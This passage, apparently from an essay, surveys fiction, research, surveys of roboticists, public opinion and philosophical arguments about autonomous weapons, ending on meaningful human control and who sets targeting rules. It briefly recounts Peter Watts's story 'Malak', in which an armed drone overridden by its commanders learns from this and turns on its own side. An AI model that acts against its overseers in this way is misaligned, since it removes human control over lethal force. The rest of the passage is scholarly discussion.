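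The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) uses the same idea. Tiny drones with cameras and explosive charges hunt down politicians and then students who have shared a political video. The drones identify their victims almost perfectly and rarely harm anyone else. The film therefore separates two questions that other stories combine, which are whether a weapon can identify its targets and whether those targets may be killed. Its drones are accurate, but the killings are still crimes. Better recognition would make the drones more dangerous, and an ethical governor wouldn't help because the people who launch them wouldn't install one.

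*Slaughterbots* also complicates the contrast between fiction and research. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped make the film and speaks at the end, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva.

### What the stories leave out

None of these works gives an error rate. ED-209 kills one man, but the audience never learns how many earlier demonstrations it had passed. A story usually follows one failure, which can show that a rule can fail but not how often it would, or whether a frightened policeman would do worse. The opposite mistake, holding fire when an attack would have been lawful, makes a dull scene and seldom appears.

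Proportionality is almost as rare. Fictional robots tend to meet enemies who are alone, or victims whom nobody could lawfully attack. The main exception is Peter Watts's short story "Malak" (2010), whose central character is an armed drone with new software for weighing expected civilian deaths against the value of a target. When the drone calls off an attack, its commanders override it. It learns from these episodes and eventually turns on its own side. This is a real problem, because software that learns from overrides may learn something its owners didn't intend. But the story opens with a quotation from a 2008 report on the ethics of military robots, so by then writers were also taking ideas from researchers.

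### Counting the research

Most scholarship on the question comes from outside robotics. Michael Schmitt and Marco Sassòli are lawyers, Robert Sparrow and Andreas Matthias are philosophers, and campaigners and law students wrote *Losing Humanity*. Social scientists have begun to study the stories people tell about armed AI, and one chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) sorts these stories into types and surveys how familiar they are. If all this counts as research, the complaint that fiction discusses the question more is false, because the legal literature alone treats proportionality in more detail than any novel.

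Engineers have written much less. Nobody seems to have published a count of robotics papers on rules for attack. The closest thing is *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on how to build machines that behave ethically. It searched eight databases for papers describing an ethical machine that had been built or could be built from the description. The searches returned 706 results, including any duplicates, and 37 met the criteria. Following up references and other work by the same researchers brought the total to 49 papers, which described 48 machines.

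Those 49 papers cover every use of ethical machines, with no limit on how old a paper could be. By comparison, ICRA, one of the main robotics conferences, now publishes more than 1,000 papers in a typical year. The field was small enough for the surveyors to send a draft to 45 system authors and ask whether the descriptions were right. Of the 18 who replied, 12 suggested changes, mostly minor.

The figure overcounts research on targeting because many ethical machines have nothing to do with weapons. It also misses some relevant work, because the search required the word "implementation" together with a phrase such as "machine ethics" or "robot ethics". A paper about obeying rules of engagement that didn't use those words could be found only through the follow-up search. The survey also excluded books, theses and unpublished work, and it could not cover secret research. Even if the true number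 were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with the rest of robotics.

Arkin's laboratory produced a noticeable part of the robotics research on this question. The web page for his Army project lists ten publications, two of which report opinion surveys. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* found no agreement among engineers working on ethical machines about which ethical theory suits which use, or about how to check objectively that a finished system works.

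Roboticists also discussed the subject less formally. In March 2013 the website Robohub asked several of them how robots would shape the future of warfare. Raffaello D'Andrea, known for his work on flying robots, answered that he didn't know and that the more important question was what role robots should have in war.

### What roboticists said when someone asked

Roboticists may have had opinions on the question even if they didn't publish them in journals. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports an online survey conducted as part of the Army project. Moshkina and Arkin advertised it at robotics conferences, in magazines and on discussion boards, and e-mailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. They received 430 usable responses, including 234 from people with experience of robotics research.

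One set of questions was about whether it was acceptable to take human life, within the laws of war, in four situations such as open warfare on foreign territory. The figures below are the average share of each group that agreed. Some people belong to more than one group.

| Group | Number of people | A human soldier | A robot that a soldier controls | An autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 234 | 65% | 54% | 31% |
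| Military experience | 127 | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| General public | 116 | 64% | 49% | 25% |

In every group, support fell as the machine gained control. Support also depended on how the questions were worded. When they named roles such as sentry or scout and didn't mention killing, 53 per cent of the roboticists accepted an autonomous robot. Of all the roboticists, 67 per cent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers do.

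A second paper under the same main title covers only the roboticists, who might themselves design autonomous robots. Moshkina and Arkin report that 71 per cent of them would hold the designer significantly responsible if an autonomous robot killed someone in error, compared with 42 per cent if the robot was under a soldier's control. Roboticists raised in the United States were more willing than the others to accept both soldiers and robots in lethal roles.

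The sample limits what anyone can conclude. People chose to take part, so those interested in the topic are probably over-represented, and 27 per cent of the roboticists also had military experience. Moshkina and Arkin believe they reached roboticists better than the other groups, which is plausible, but good advertising doesn't remove self-selection. Forty-three per cent of the incomplete responses stopped where the questions about using soldiers and robots began, and Moshkina and Arkin suggest on this basis that people gave up out of discomfort. The long grids of questions also began there, so boredom is another explanation.

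The two papers give different figures for one result. The first gives figures that add up to 56 per cent of roboticists agreeing that a robot should be able to refuse an order it interprets as unethical. The second gives 66 per cent, which is the first paper's figure for the general public, so a copying error seems likely. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding that many roboticists had views on lethal robots by 2007, even though hardly any had published on them.

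### Why did so few of them work on it?

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, described to Singer how a researcher can drift into military work. The researcher begins with a harmless project. At the first renewal, the funding officer asks only for a military example in the proposal. By the next, money for pure research has run low and the laboratory needs to offer a practical application. Later, the researcher visits commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. Nobody in this account asks the researcher to study when a weapon should fire. KCUR (2014), a Kansas City radio station, reported that it was hard to find an academic roboticist who had never taken military funding. Singer told the station that when one roboticist, who was building a baseball-playing robot for the Navy, said he had nothing to do with war, Singer replied that catching a fly ball is a lot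 like intercepting a missile.

Funding explains which projects grow, but armies have paid for some work on this subject. The US Army modestly funded Arkin's governor, DARPA funded the ASIMOV programme, and the Swiss defence department paid for part of the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Armies seem to have neglected the subject more than they suppressed it, although researchers who depend on military money may be reluctant to investigate whether that is true.

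Secret work could make the public record look emptier than the field is. Singer said in 2009 that he had come across four Pentagon research projects on aspects of armed autonomy, at a time when people were assuring him that armed autonomy would never happen. He compared the subject to Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid saying. But outsiders can't estimate how much of the secret work concerns rules for attack, and secrecy can't explain why the many academics who publish everything they do don't discuss those rules.

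An engineer can reasonably say that a rule about combatants is useless until a robot can recognise a combatant. This is the strongest professional reason for working on cameras first, and the error rates of target recognition support it. It is a weaker reason for never working on the rule, since the simulated drone in the REBAR tests recognised civilians well and still had no effective rule about bystanders.

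*The Ethics Of Killer Apps* (Singer, 2010) gives several examples of people in robotics treating ethics as someone else's job. One robotics professor found ethical discussions difficult because they required "a philosopher's hat", which he didn't have. Another wrote to complain that Singer had troubled his students by asking them to think about the ethics of their work. A scientist working for the Pentagon told Singer that robotics raised no real ethical or legal problems unless a machine repeatedly killed the wrong people, and "then it's just a product recall issue". In a 2009 survey of 25 leading figures chosen by the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, 60 per cent foresaw no social, ethical or moral problems.

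The 60 per cent was only 15 of 25 people, and an industry's leading figures have a reason to deny that it has problems. Singer also picked his anecdotes to make a point. Still, the anecdotes are consistent with a field that has little training in ethics and, as he noted, no professional code like the one that guides doctors. He contrasted it with the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its annual budget for the ethical, legal and social questions it raised.

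Engineers weren't the only ones who put the subject off. In the interview *P.W. Singer on the Ethics of New Military Technologies*, Singer recalls a Red Cross official asking how anyone could waste time on it when so much else was going wrong in the world. The International Committee of the Red Cross now publishes detailed positions on autonomous weapons, so this reluctance has passed.

### Researchers who refused

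Some roboticists kept away from the subject because they objected to the weapons. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan says he stopped taking military money after a DARPA-funded research post in 1977–78. He had been studying how people form mental maps of places, and he found that the military agencies most interested in the results wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles. KCUR names Illah Nourbakhsh as another of the few roboticists who avoid military funding.

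Researchers later began to refuse collectively. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, published an open letter that thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and compared researchers who did not want to build them to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies sent the United Nations a similar warning. In 2018 more than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. They ended the boycott when the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

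Employees also protested. Flash Forward's *Should a Robot Be Allowed to Kill* (2021) collects coverage of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google staff signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. An employee of Clarifai, a smaller AI company, also quit and publicly explained why. Maven's software labelled images and did not fire anything, so these refusals went well beyond autonomous weapons. Not all of them lasted, and in 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

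The letters count as discussion by researchers, and they are far more prominent than any paper on ethical governors. But they are about whether anyone should build the weapons. They don't cover how a robot should treat a man who drops a rifle, because the people who signed them want no robot to face that decision. A researcher who thinks this way has a good reason not to help write the rules, since a plausible set of rules makes a weapon easier to buy. The work then falls to people with fewer objections, so if governments build the weapons anyway, the researchers most worried about civilians will have had the least influence on the software.

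Some people on opposite sides of this debate have worked together. The publication list on Ronald Craig Arkin's Georgia Tech page includes a 2019 article on regulating autonomous weapons that he wrote with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two of the best-known supporters of a ban.

### Do the stories shape what people think?

Fiction could matter by making people afraid, even if it contained little analysis. Supporters of autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of exploiting this fear with the phrase "killer robots". Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the accusation and summarised the results for Good Authority.

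Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and asked them which films and series on a list of science fiction they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of fictional robots before they gave their opinion, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

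Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had reached the same conclusion about the label in an earlier analysis. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

The experiment is good evidence against the charge that a two-word slogan created the opposition, but weaker evidence that films don't matter. The researchers could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films a person had seen, so heavy viewers may differ from other people in ways that explain their views. And nearly every American already knows roughly what a Terminator is, so a reminder in a survey would change very little even if the films had shaped everyone's opinion years earlier.

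Practical information seems to have a larger effect. In an experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, opposition fell from 48 to 27 per cent when people were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones, according to *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) objects that all his scenarios except the baseline favoured the weapons. That is a fair criticism of the 27 per cent as a measure of public opinion, but the experiment still shows that opinions move when people hear about a benefit.

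Other polls find more opposition. In a 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, 67 per cent supported a ban. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* describes the sample as just over 1,000 people in 54 countries, but not representative of all of them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports a larger Ipsos poll in which opponents could choose from several concerns. Two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction, which is the only one of these three concerns that films usually use as a plot.

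Fiction may have had more influence on specialists. In *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*, Singer (2009) says that when he asked one group of human-rights experts about uncrewed warfare, they cited *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *RoboCop* with the same weight as the Geneva Conventions. At another organisation, two leaders argued about whether the combat in *Star Trek* was realistic enough for its codes to guide real decisions. He also says every roboticist knows Asimov's laws by heart. Only 18 per cent of the roboticists in Moshkina and Arkin's survey thought the media had strongly influenced their attitude to robots, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, has since interviewed leading campaigners about this influence, which is a better way to study it than collecting anecdotes.

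Singer also links stories to national attitudes. He argues that Asians worry less about armed robots because Japanese readers grew up with the heroic Astro Boy, while robots in Western fiction have rebelled against their makers since the play *R.U.R.* in 1921. This contrast is too simple. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* has a chapter on the dispute in Japan, and its illustrations include both Astro Boy and a manga about whether killer robots are coming.

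### When the complaint was true

Until about 2006, the complaint that fiction discussed the question more than robotics research did was true by almost any reasonable measure. Asimov's "Runaround" was by then more than 60 years old, and Dick, Laumer and the makers of *RoboCop* had each shown a different way a robot's rules could fail. Robotics had no program that reasoned about whom to attack. Moshkina and Arkin believed their survey was the first formal one to ask roboticists about lethal robots. The complaint was still a fair description of the field when *Wired for War* appeared in 2009, though Arkin's laboratory was already an exception.

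Fiction no longer discusses the content of the rules more than robotics research does. Arkin's table of acceptable harm is specific enough to dispute cell by cell, and the REBAR and WARBENCH tests measured how well software keeps within set limits. No story supplies numbers like these, and without them nobody can tell whether one rule is safer than another.

The complaint is still partly true of how much attention robotics gives the subject. A few dozen papers and a handful of funded programmes are very little for a field of this size, especially now that armed ground robots are in use. But more discussion wouldn't necessarily mean more restraint. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that ethics is disappearing from warfare as armies build AI into everything they do. That claim is about how armies behave, so it could be true even as the number of papers grows.

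Engineers are also behind lawyers and philosophers on some problems. Lawyers and philosophers have written about soldiers who fake injury and owners who switch off a safety rule, but few published designs deal with either. The clearest example is recognising surrender, which Arkin's algorithm leaves out. A laboratory could stage the boardroom scene from *RoboCop* a thousand times with an unloaded robot, varying the people, guns and floors, and count how often the robot stopped when the person dropped the gun. No such figure appears to be public for any armed ground robot.

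## Is it wrong to let a machine decide even if it follows the rules?

Suppose a robot held its fire whenever someone in front of it dropped a gun, and passed every other test an army's lawyers could devise. Some people would think it wrong not to use the robot, because soldiers often break the rules. Others would still object to letting it decide whom to kill, because they doubt that anyone could be held responsible for the deaths or that a machine can treat its victims as people.

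### Arkin's case that robots could behave better than soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, doesn't expect armed robots to behave perfectly. He argues that they could keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do:

1. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war, even after training.
2. Many of these violations come from fear, anger, revenge and stress.
3. A robot feels none of these, and its owners need not care whether it survives.
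4. A robot that recognised its targets well enough could therefore break the law less often than soldiers do.
5. Using it would save civilian lives, so engineers should try to build it.

The point about survival is the most persuasive. A soldier who sees a figure holding something may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can wait, and its commander can accept losing it. Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report crimes, which might deter some of them.

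Several of these advantages come from having no crew on board and don't require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can also wait, and a camera doesn't need to be mounted on a weapon to record a crime. But a remote operator may still be angry or tired, and Arkin adds that people who kill from a great distance can lose the sense that they are killing anyone. His case for autonomous firing therefore depends mostly on the failings of people who are not in danger. Software also has failings, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

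His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. Arkin quotes these figures from it:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
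| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, and 17 per cent agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

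These figures are good evidence that many trained soldiers do not accept the principles behind the law. They don't show how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. "Mistreating" meant needlessly hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property, and a robot guarding a road would not stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner. Most of the other answers are opinions. Those who "did not agree" that they would report a comrade may include the undecided, but *Warfare* presents them all as people who would not report. On the other hand, troops may have been reluctant to admit mistreatment, so the 10 per cent could be too low.

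Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which a third of the men in moderate combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in murdering non-combatants. The figure includes witnesses, and thirty men can witness a single murder, so it doesn't show how many took part in one.

Some of the problems in the survey have remedies that don't involve robots. A third of the marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians, and better leadership could change that. Commanders are responsible for other atrocities. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, subjugation and profit, and observes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a commander who thinks this way can still choose a robot's targets, and the robot will not be appalled by them. Even soldiers' reluctance to shoot, which Arkin discusses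 as a failing, has some value, because some people survived when a soldier did not want to kill them. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, only 15 per cent of whom had fired at enemy positions, though historians have since disputed the figure.

In notes for the radio programme The World, Arkin limited his claim to "the so-called war after next" and accepted that public debate might lead to a ban. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports him, arguing that a robot has to do better than the average soldier, not be morally perfect. But if an army could give the robot's sensors and warnings to a human operator, the robot should have to do better than a person with that help.

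*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues against a ban, at least for now, partly because these weapons could spare soldiers psychological harm and the moral burden of killing. The harm is real, and Arkin reports that 115 American soldiers killed themselves in 2007. But the moral burden may also be one reason people hesitate to kill.

### Which objections would disappear if the robot worked?

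Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains a complaint by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that most objections to autonomous weapons are contingent. They concern the defects of particular machines, so they would lose their force if engineers removed the defects. The main objections can be sorted by this test:

| Objection | Could better engineering answer it? |
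|---|---|
| The robot will mistake civilians for combatants | Yes, if recognition became good enough |
| The robot puts civilians at unfair risk | Yes, if it made them safer than soldiers do |
| Nobody can write moral judgment down as rules | Perhaps, if software could learn it |
| Nobody is responsible for what the robot does | Partly, if its behaviour were predictable and well recorded |
| A machine cannot grasp what a life is worth | No |
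| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | No, unless it became a very different kind of thing |

Even the first answer needs qualifying, because engineers cannot settle how many mistakes are acceptable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure.

### Who is responsible for a robot's war crime?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has recognised the surrender and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial. Sparrow argues as follows:

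1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the people it kills.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
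5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

He defends the first premise as the least respect an army owes its enemies, arguing that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to a weapon that routinely leaves nobody to blame. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be blamed for them.

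The argument applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims. Sparrow accepts that a commander can be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as she is when an artillery shell lands off target. No robot known to be fighting in Ukraine revises its own aims, and neither does Arkin's ethical governor. A machine-learned classifier is a harder case because, although it has no aims, its makers cannot predict which farmers it will mistake for soldiers.

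Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject Sparrow's third premise using his own comparison to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed because they armed the children knowing what would probably happen. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives a gun to a machine that is almost competent to use it is negligent and responsible for the results.

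This reply works when the crime was foreseeable. Simpson and Müller compare a robot that has passed every reasonable test to a bridge. Engineers have to build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it is marked for 5 tons and collapses under a 7-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame.

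For armed robots, the government must set the standard and license the design, engineers must meet the standard, and commanders must stay within the stated conditions of use. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame if all of them do so and the robot still kills a civilian, but they deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a known side effect of a drug that is valuable overall.

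This is a good answer to the claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit, since many deaths in ordinary life have none. It works less well in war, because the people who cross a bridge usually benefit from it and can complain to the government that approved it, while the villagers near an armed robot had no say in its tolerance level, which a foreign army may have chosen to suit itself.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This resembles the signature in Arkin's design, but a general or a minister has more control than an operator over whether the army uses such robots.

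Criminal law limits what such a promise can achieve. A crime usually requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which a machine lacks. The overview *Warfare* replies that a person still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some civil liability requires only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state can therefore promise to compensate every family, and a minister can promise to resign, but neither promise can make the minister guilty of a murder she did not intend or foresee.

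Two further replies deny that the problem exists. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the fourth premise. Sparrow's strong answer is that docking a robot's pay or dismantling it would not be punishment unless its suffering could move us as a person's does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that his position rests on an incoherent assumption. His argument does require an unusual machine, one independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not enough to bear any itself. His case fails as an argument against current weapons, but it remains a good reason not to imprison an officer for a classifier's mistake she could not have foreseen.

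### When is it fair to put civilians at risk?

Simpson and Müller think the important question is whether armed robots distribute risk fairly. They don't simply count deaths, because a policy can save lives overall and still treat some people unfairly. Their examples, two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman, involve 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying:

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
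|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the equal reduction, but a million people face five times their original risk to make others safer. The fourth policy is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that using armed robots can resemble the fourth policy, because the soldiers they replace face no risk and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from human soldiers.

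Simpson and Müller require that the risk of unjust death for the enemy's civilians be lower with the robots than with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. An army may not make foreign civilians less safe to protect its own soldiers. If a robot meets both conditions, they consider some rate of error morally permissible, and give the illustration of one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants. They add that a legal demand for perfect reliability might still reduce unjust deaths through the incentive it creates. They think robots could soon meet the conditions when hunting armoured vehicles and artillery, and sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban."

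A lower average risk for civilians should not be enough to meet these conditions, because Simpson and Müller want the policy to be justifiable to each person. Suppose a robot makes most villagers safer but often mistakes one local farming tool for a rifle. The farmers who carry that tool are in the same position as the million people in the third policy. The second condition also means that a robot should not fire on its own if a human operator could feasibly make it safer.

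Comparing risk within one war also leaves out the possibility of more wars. If leaders start wars more readily when their own soldiers stay at home, civilians could face more danger overall even if each war became safer for them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this and present their conditions as necessary, without claiming they are sufficient.

### Does death by machine violate dignity?

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a lawyer who was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an objection that does not depend on error rates. In outline, it runs:

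1. Killing someone is compatible with her dignity only if a person who can grasp the value of her life decides that she should die.
2. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
3. Letting a machine make that decision therefore violates her dignity, even if she is a lawful target.

The objection applies to killing soldiers as well as civilians. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the Holy See also considers it wrong in itself to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. Sparrow (2016) later developed a related argument in *Robots and respect* that these weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. The argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be directed at him as a person.

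Critics reply that many accepted weapons would fail the same test. A mine doesn't grasp the value of anything, and a gunner firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

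A defender of dignity can answer the comparison with mines by condemning mines too, as Sparrow did in 2007 when he argued that nobody takes responsibility for who dies when an army uses anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a better counterexample, since few people think that shelling an enemy trench is wrong in itself. But the gunner has decided to attack the people who are in that trench now, while an officer who sends a robot into a valley for a day has only decided to attack whoever turns up and matches a description. If she activates the robot for two minutes against a column she can see, her decision is much closer to the gunner's. The objection is therefore more convincing against missions that are long or cover wide areas than against every use of an autonomous weapon.

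Simpson and Müller expect the sense of disrespect to fade as robots become familiar, as it did with artillery and supermarket self-checkout machines. This is one of their weaker arguments, because people can get used to something that is wrong. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997.

A harder problem for the dignity objection is that following it could kill more civilians. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, while robots would kill five. Using the soldiers would mean that five more civilians died so that a human made each decision. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to those five. A supporter can correctly reply that no robot has achieved such a record, but then the objection depends on error rates after all. Dignity is more plausible as one serious consideration than as an absolute bar, and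 it counts most where robots would save few lives or none.

### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, tried to find objections that would survive any improvement in the technology. They offer two. The first is about rules:

1. Good moral judgment cannot be reduced to a set of rules.
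2. A machine can only follow a set of rules.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise good moral judgment.

The first premise is plausible, and lawyers have a similar difficulty with standards such as "excessive" harm. The second is outdated, and The Gradient's essay criticizes the objection for neglecting machine learning. Learned software doesn't need a written list of moral rules, so philosophers' failure to produce one doesn't prove that the software must judge badly. Testing can show whether it judges well, and even the best model in the WARBENCH tests sometimes broke legal limits.

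The second objection allows that a machine might always choose the right target:

1. There is something wrong with a killing if the killer does not act for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. There is therefore something wrong with letting a machine kill, even if it makes no mistakes.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, so they should also be uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon if it resembles the sociopath.

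The unease may have another source, however. People expect a racist or a sociopath to break the rules eventually, and it is hard to set that expectation aside even when a philosopher stipulates that he won't. Purves and colleagues also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They concede that a mine able to spare civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to a simple pressure mine, because only the first selects whom to kill. They think the mine that spares civilians could still be better overall, and surely it would be.

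*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real armies contain people who may act for bad reasons, whereas a machine cannot hate anyone. On this view, it is better to use a weapon that has no reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound. (He is not the Simpson who wrote with Müller.)

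Most current weapons may not need to act for the right reasons, because the people who use them can. We judge a shooting by the reasons of the person who fired. Similarly, if an officer activates a robot to stop an armoured column, her reasons may be what matters, but only if the robot's attacks still reflect them when she is not there to supervise.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Its supporters want people, not computers, to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. The phrase became popular before anyone had explained in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a weapon must meet.

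The first condition, called **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Getting the right answer today is not enough. The system would have to detect whether children were present, and hold fire if they were. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost without error by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with the same flaw could have an excellent test record without being under meaningful control.

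The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justly blame her for those effects. She need not be watching when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

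These conditions explain why a person in the loop may not be enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but doesn't know whether any of them is justified. A commander, however, might keep meaningful control without approving each shot, if she understood the weapon and confined it to a place where it could respond properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree here with Asaro, who insists that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

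They also disagree with the scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient. Their practical objection is that a procedure can require a general to assess such a weapon before using it, but cannot make her competent to do so. She would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

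Their account shows how a responsibility gap can open even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know that a robot often fails to recognise wounded soldiers, but assume that the commander will allow for it. The commander knows that she is responsible for using the robot, but her training has led her to overestimate it. As a result, no one both knows about the flaw and feels responsible for using the robot. Better training might close this gap, but better sensors would not necessarily do so.

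Meaningful human control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians may meet both of its conditions and is still plainly guilty of a crime. Such control also would not satisfy someone who believes that a person must weigh each life before ending it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not specify whose moral reasons count in the tracking condition or how reliably the weapon must respond to them. They say the answers depend on the context and on which norms apply. Two armies could therefore test the same robot, choose different thresholds, and disagree about whether it was under meaningful human control.

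## Who sets the rules, and what have governments agreed?

No international body decides how sure a robot must be before it fires, or how much human control is enough. Several groups of people, who may never meet, each fix part of its decision rule. Suppose an army posts an armed robot to guard a road at night:

| Who | What they fix | For the robot on the road |
|---|---|---|
| States, through treaties and custom | Limits that bind everyone below them | It may not attack civilians |
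| A defence ministry, through national policy | Which weapons the army may field, and who must approve them | Three senior officials have to sign |
| A headquarters, through rules of engagement | When units may use force in this mission | It may fire only at vehicles that pass the roadblock |
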